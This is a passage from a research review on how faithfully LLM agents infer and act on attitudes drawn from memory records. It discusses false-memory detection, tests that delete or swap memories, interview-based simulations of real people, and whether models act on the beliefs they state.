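Here $h$ is the hidden state, $q_i$ is the question from example $i$, and $M_{-i}$ is the memory without that example. FAME then checks whether the shift moves the model towards the answer it should give. The state should move away from "positive" for the negative review with the tag, but stay for the positive review without the tag.

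The table reports AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen case of false memory above a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Changed question | FAME | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Negative review with the tag | 0.922 | 0.782 |
| Positive review without the tag | 0.966 | 0.757 |
| Tweet instead of film review | 0.869 | 0.788 |
| Unusual version numbering | 0.762 | 0.652 |

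On harder benchmarks of mathematics, programming and reasoning, FAME scored between 0.716 and 0.861.

The first row overstates the method's advantage. One alternative measured only how far the hidden state moved and treated a large movement as a warning. It scored 0.078, far worse than guessing, because a sound model's hidden state should move in this test. Treating a *small* movement as the warning would have raised the score to 0.922, the same as FAME's. The gain here came from knowing in advance whether the state should change. An experimenter who alters memories of Dana would also have to decide that beforehand.

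Tran and colleagues also conclude that answers alone cannot reveal false memory, because the model was similarly confident in its false and correct answers. That is a good reason not to rely on confidence, but these tasks have known answers, so comparing the model's answer with the correct one would still expose a mistake. Attitudes seldom have a known answer, so a signal from inside the model would be more useful there. However, nobody has shown that FAME works for attitudes, and it needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell online access to models usually don't provide.

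Adding examples to the memory sometimes made the errors more common because each one repeated the same misleading pattern. An agent could have the same problem if all its memories of Dana came from meetings.

### Deleting, reversing and swapping memories of one person

These methods suggest a direct test for attitudes. Take an agent with memories of two colleagues, Dana and Omar, change the memories of one of them, and measure the agent's stance toward both. Suppose that a judge who doesn't know which record the agent had rates each stance from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). If $v(e\mid R)$ is the average rating for person $e$ over repeated runs with record $R$, the effect of changing the record to $R'$ is

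$$\Delta(e)=v(e\mid R')-v(e\mid R)$$

The next table gives the results a faithful agent should produce, using the ten memories of Dana from earlier and an invented set in which Omar is always late and does poor work.

| Change to the record | Stance toward Dana | Stance toward Omar |
|---|---|---|
| None | Values her work but is annoyed by her lateness | Dislikes working with him |
| Delete all memories of Dana | No attitude | No change |
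| Reverse the eight relevant memories of Dana | Likes her punctuality but distrusts her work | No change |
| Swap the two names throughout | Dislikes working with her | Values his work but is annoyed by his lateness |
| Change how Dana takes her coffee | No change | No change |

Each change can catch a different fault. After the deletion, any feeling the agent claims to have about Dana is confabulation. A prompt that requires an attitude, like Matyas and colleagues', would probably produce some. The swap exposes attitudes that come from a name or from the model's general habits. The coffee change shows how much the stance shifts when nothing relevant has changed, and repeated runs with the original record show how much it varies by chance.

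When Dana's record is reversed, the judge should rate her work and her punctuality separately. Her record is mixed, so reversing it replaces one mixed attitude with another, and a single overall rating might hardly change even if the agent responded perfectly. The rewritten memories should also be as long, vivid and certain as the originals, since Kwon's results show that wording alone can change what a model does.

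Deleting a memory completely is hard because memory systems derive other memories from it. Deleting a message leaves those derived memories in place, and there can be many of them. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists reliably removing such derived claims as an open problem. An experimenter should therefore edit the source record and rebuild everything else from it, including reflections, summaries and any ledger of attitudes. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe a system that would make this easy, because it keeps the raw history and rebuilds its beliefs about the user whenever that history changes.

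Changing the memories or their wording tests the inferred state. Swapping the states themselves, as suggested earlier for the Festinger actors, would show whether those states affect what the agent does.

No published study appears to have run this test on an inferred attitude, but several have run parts of it on other things. *HEART-Bench* (2026) gave 16 models memories of fictional characters and asked what each character would choose. All 16 did best with relevant memories of the right character, and did worse with another character's memories than with random memories of the right one. In *APeB* (2026), a test on shopping choices, three models did about as well with a stranger's history as with no history. Both studies show that it matters whose memories the model has, but they replace all the memories at once and measure choices instead of attitudes.

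Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, ran a test closer to swapping Dana and Omar. Six agents answered questions together while a program kept statistics on how useful each agent had found each of the others. The researchers then reassigned these statistics to the wrong agents. With one of two models, the agents chose whom to consult less well than with the correct statistics. With the other, the difference was too uncertain to tell whether the reassignment had an effect. A selection formula used the statistics, so no model had to infer an opinion of anyone.

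Reversing the memories could also make an agent look more responsive than it is if the new memories state the feeling outright. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether models notice that an event in a user's life has changed a preference. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Gemini 4 Argon. The reversed memories of Dana should therefore describe only what she did, so that the agent has to infer how the worker feels about it.

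## Evidence from later behaviour and people's own answers

When an agent represents a real person, researchers can ask that person whether an inferred attitude is right. They can also put an attitude into an agent's prompt and see whether the agent acts on it. Neither check uses the record, so an attitude can do well on both without being faithful to it.

### Two-hour interviews as the record

Several of the researchers behind the 2023 town later built agents of real people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. Participants told their life stories and gave their views on subjects such as race and policing. The source record for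 each agent was the interview transcript, which fitted whole into the prompt, so the agents avoided the search problem in Dana's case.

The agents also had inferred states, called expert reflections. The program had GPT-4o take notes on each transcript four times, once each as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each survey question, the model picked the most suitable expert, and the program added that expert's notes to the transcript.

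The printed notes on one participant vary in how well the interview supports them. The demographer's note mostly restates his job and income. The political scientist's note records that he is a Republican who supports abortion rights and legal marijuana, which should stop the model from predicting that he agrees with his party on everything. The psychologist's note lists "a strong desire for personal freedom and self-determination", inferred from his enjoyment of travelling for work and his view that his mother is overprotective. Under the marks used for Nigel, that claim counts as stretched. The printed prompt also required more than five observations from each expert, even if the interview contained little relevant to that expert's field.

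### Scoring against a person's own consistency

Participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of people's backgrounds, behaviour and opinions, and answered them again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The agents matched the first set of answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

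$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{agent's accuracy}}{\text{person's own consistency}}=\frac{0.6885}{0.8125}\approx 0.85$$

Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so four facts already achieved most of this.

The division sensibly allows for people who change their answers, but scores can exceed 1.0. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Their answers on two occasions will agree $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time, while an agent that always gives the usual answer will be right 90% of the time and score $0.90/0.82\approx1.10$. A score of 0.85 is therefore more than 0.15 below the highest possible score.

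In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions, such as one about the participant's highest degree, after a screening found that the interview had asked them in nearly the same words. The original paper had stated that the interview did not directly include the survey's questions. Removing the 27 lowered the accuracy of the interview-based agents from 72.4% to 69.4%. The next table covers the remaining 150 questions, a personality questionnaire and five games played for money. For the games, it shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

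| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
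| The person, two weeks later | about 80% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The 2024 version found interviews clearly better than survey answers for prediction, but the revision found no difference between them on the survey questions. The earlier test withheld every answer in the same category as the question, while the later one withheld only the answer to be predicted.

The revision also dropped the expert reflections. Accuracy on all 177 questions still rose from 68.85% to 72.4%, although the newer model may have made up for their absence. The agents' success is therefore evidence about what a model can do with a whole interview, but little evidence about how accurate the notes are.

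Matching a person's answers also doesn't establish that an agent resembles them more broadly. In Scientific American's *Can a generative AI agent accurately mimic my personality*, a reporter who met an agent built from their own interview recognised the likeness but found it "warped and twisted". This is one person's impression, but multiple-choice questions could easily miss what prompted it.

### Right answers that the interview does not support

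To check how often the interviews contained the survey answers, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 participants' transcripts and classify whether each participant had stated the answer to each survey question, implied it, or done neither. By the model's classification, participants had stated the answer for 10.5% of questions and had stated or implied it for 41.4%. The share stated or implied was lower for questions on political attitudes and voting (26%) and on social and moral attitudes (24%).

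Even if the interview-based agents got every question in the 41.4% right, they would need another 28 percentage points from the remaining questions to reach 69.4%. At least two-fifths of their correct answers were therefore to questions for which Opus found no clear basis in the interview.

The "implied" label was also applied generously to some answers. One participant's remark that they usually vote in every election is good evidence that they voted in 2016. But another's view of the death penalty was inferred from their description of themselves as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". The interview did not establish that this person opposes the death penalty, though most Americans who describe themselves that way may well do so. A strict checker would probably call the answer a guess from a stereotype, even if it was correct.

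An agent making a prediction only has to pick the most likely option. If several weak clues make it 60% likely that someone opposes the death penalty, the agent should predict opposition, and will be right more often than not. Storing "opposes the death penalty" in an attitude component on the same evidence would imply far more certainty than the record supports. On questions where Opus found no clear basis, the agents did about five points better than those with only demographic facts. Weak clues may well have helped, though Opus may also have missed some support.

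One test in the revision measures reliance on stereotypes by comparing an agent's answers with the person's own and with those predicted from demographic facts alone. Agents built from short self-descriptions agreed with the demographic prediction 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Agents with both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the prediction. Peng and colleagues had also found, in 2026, that simulated people lean toward the stereotype. A detailed record reduced this problem, which partly answers their criticism. The small margin suggests that many answers still fit both the person and the stereotype.

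### How far one opinion licenses another

When a record contains one opinion but not another, the model may infer the second from the first. Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, measured how well this works. They used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 disputed statements from −3 (certainly false) to 3 (certainly true), with no zero. A factor analysis sorted the statements into nine groups whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. One group covered ghosts and other supernatural matters, and another covered partisan issues such as gun control and climate change.

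Each agent received a participant's demographic details and, in some versions, that person's answer to the most representative statement in one group. The agent then rated other statements. The table gives the average distance between its ratings and the person's.

| What the agent knew | ChatGPT | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
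| The same, plus an opinion from another group | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| The same, plus an opinion from the same group | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

An opinion from the same group helped every model, while one from another group barely helped or made things worse. When Chuang and colleagues also included a reversed wording of the opinion, with the opposite answer, ChatGPT's error rose only from 1.34 to 1.41, so the agents were not simply copying the number they were given.

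The error fell much more for some groups of opinions than for others. Giving ChatGPT a person's view on whether people can talk with the dead cut its error on other supernatural claims from 2.58 to 1.26. Giving it their view of gun control cut its error on other partisan claims only from 1.41 to 1.34, so one opinion may be weak evidence for another even within a group. The best average error was still more than one step on the scale.

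Models also tend to overestimate how closely people's opinions go together. In the 2026 revision, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 among agents given only demographic facts, and 0.38 among agents given the interviews and survey answers. A model that fills gaps in a record this way will often be right about people with typical combinations of views but wrong about others, such as Republicans who support abortion rights.

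An agent that starts with the right opinion may still not change it as a person would. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to repeat an established study of how people's beliefs change in social networks. The models failed to reproduce people's initial beliefs, and overall they shifted toward the beliefs of those around them more than people did.

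### Revising a guess when the reply is unexpected

During a conversation, an agent can repeatedly check what it has inferred about someone. *ToM-agent* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps several candidate sets of beliefs, desires and intentions for the person it is talking to, each with a confidence level. Before the person replies, the agent predicts the reply from the most likely set. It then scores how similar the predicted and actual replies are, from 0 to 1, and uses the score to revise the candidate sets and their confidence levels.

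A good prediction is weak evidence if other explanations predict the same reply. Suppose the office worker suspects that Dana is looking for another job and predicts that she will turn down a new project. She does, but she might also have done so because she had too much work. For two candidate beliefs $b_1$ and $b_2$ and a reply $u$, the correct revision is

$$\frac{P(b_1\mid u)}{P(b_2\mid u)}=\frac{P(b_1)}{P(b_2)}\times\frac{P(u\mid b_1)}{P(u\mid b_2)}$$

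If Dana is equally likely to refuse in either case, the last fraction is 1, and the worker should be no surer than before.

ToM-agent partly allows for this. The model also predicts the reply that would follow if its inference were wrong and compares it with the actual reply. This resembles estimating the denominator of the last fraction. But the model still generates the confidence levels itself, and two sentences can have similar wording but imply different beliefs.

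Yang and colleagues report that the method helped in simulated conversations about emotional support and persuasion. Both speakers were language models, and the researchers gave one of them beliefs that the other had to discover. The beliefs generated by the model tended toward common sense, so they could have been guessed without using the conversation. The researchers therefore had the model also write beliefs with the opposite meaning. These unusual beliefs are a better test of faithfulness because stereotypes predict them badly.

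The same check could work for an agent that represents a real person, because the model's inferences don't affect the person's next recorded action. The check would be circular for a purely simulated worker. If the prompt includes "finds Dana unreliable" and the worker then snaps at Dana, the remark fits the attitude because the attitude helped produce it.

### Choices with money at stake

In the five games in Park and colleagues' study, participants decided whether to share money, trust a stranger or cooperate, and could earn a bonus. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and none of the agents did meaningfully better. No participant said in their interview how they would play, and Opus found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's values but not how those values affect what they do when money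 is involved.

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether agents act in line with beliefs the same model has stated. They used the Trust Game, in which a player with $10 decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B each played as 50 invented people with profiles covering age, education, politics and personality.

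Before the game, each model stated how it expected an attribute such as age to affect trust. The researchers compared this with the model's play in two ways. The first measure is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the predicted order of the groups (for example, which age group sends most) and the actual order. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The other is the effect-size gap

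$$\Delta\eta^2=\left|\hat{\eta}^2-\eta^2\right|$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the amounts sent that differences between the groups account for, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the share that the model's stated belief implies. The table gives the median over nine attributes, with the correlation before the gap.

| How the model stated its belief | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
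|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked groups by trust, without the rules of the game | 0.80 / 0.02 | 0.49 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.09 |
| Ranked groups by trust, with the rules | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.01 | 0.40 / 0.09 |
| Estimated the dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

Telling the models the rules did not help, and it halved the correlation for two of them. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking about dollars gives the best rankings, but the medians support this only for Gemma. Asking about dollars also made the models overstate how much attributes matter. For openness, a personality trait, the gap was more than half of all the variation in transfers.

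The correlations are coarse because some attributes have only a few values. Citizenship has only two values, so its correlation must be either 1 or −1. Small differences between the medians may therefore mean little.

### Giving the model its own belief

Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's stated beliefs into the prompt for the game, a method called self-conditioning. In other runs, they supplied altered beliefs instead to see whether the models would follow them. Matyas and colleagues' ledger does much the same as self-conditioning when it copies an old stance into a later prompt.

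| Belief in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | below 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Altered slightly | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Altered greatly | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Self-conditioning brought both Llama models' behaviour closer to their stated beliefs but removed the agreement in Gemma. None of the models followed the altered beliefs well. The smaller Llama model's behaviour matched its own belief perfectly but slightly contradicted a belief that differed only a little. If the model had been acting on whatever the prompt stated, it should have followed both. Its own belief may have worked because it reinforced an existing tendency, though with 50 invented people some of the pattern could be chance.

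The agents in this study had no memories. Their beliefs came from profiles and the models' training, and were mostly about groups, such as whether older people are more trusting. The results therefore cannot show whether a belief is faithful to a record, but they are evidence about the next step, where the model has to act with a stated belief in its prompt. An attitude toward Dana may have more influence there than a generalisation about age, because it concerns the person the agent is dealing with. Designers should still test each model, especially as Matyas and colleagues used Gemma 3, a later model from the family that did not respond in this study.

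When self-conditioning does work, it makes an agent more consistent with what the model wrote earlier, whether or not that was correct. If the model wrongly wrote that an agent "finds Dana unreliable", the agent will treat her unfairly every time it follows that description.

In a further test, the models forecast their own moves in a six-round game against a player who always returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5, or everything available if that was less. The forecasts were usually less accurate for rounds further ahead, but Llama 3.1 8B's error stayed flat or fell slightly against the players who returned $3 and $5. This is a reason to infer attitudes about the current situation, as Matyas and colleagues do with their prompts, rather than predict what an agent will do much later.

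All three models are old and small by current standards, and none reasons at length before answering. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that do may be more consistent.

### Why an agent may ignore a faithful conclusion

Newer models can also neglect what the program gives them. Zhao and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models neglected distilled lessons, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too. The researchers identify three causes.

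Some lessons were too vague or did not fit the task. The researchers looked at web tasks that agents completed without the lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, most of these failures happened because a lesson distracted the agent from its goal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, half the failures on map tasks came from jumping to a conclusion, such as assuming that an item existed without checking. These cases also show that the agents did not ignore the lessons altogether. Similarly, a worker's agent that "knows" Dana will be late might start the meeting without checking whether she has arrived.

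The second cause is how the model processes its prompt. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to Qwen3-32B's output. The lessons contributed little, while the steps of the current task dominated the model's later layers.

Finally, a model may not need the information it is given. On one set of factual questions, an agent answered 62% correctly with its past experience intact and between 63% and 65% when the researchers damaged that experience in various ways, apparently because the model could answer from its training. An agent that greets Dana politely may likewise be following a general habit of politeness, regardless of what its prompt contains about her.

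Agents do sometimes use condensed text. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, the agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, still far above the 60.4% they reached with demographic facts. Those summaries contained specific facts about a person that the model could not otherwise know, whereas many of the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' tests were general advice. If this difference also matters for attitudes, "is annoyed that Dana missed the start of the client visit" should affect an agent's behaviour more than "values punctuality". The more specific statement would also be easier to check against the record.
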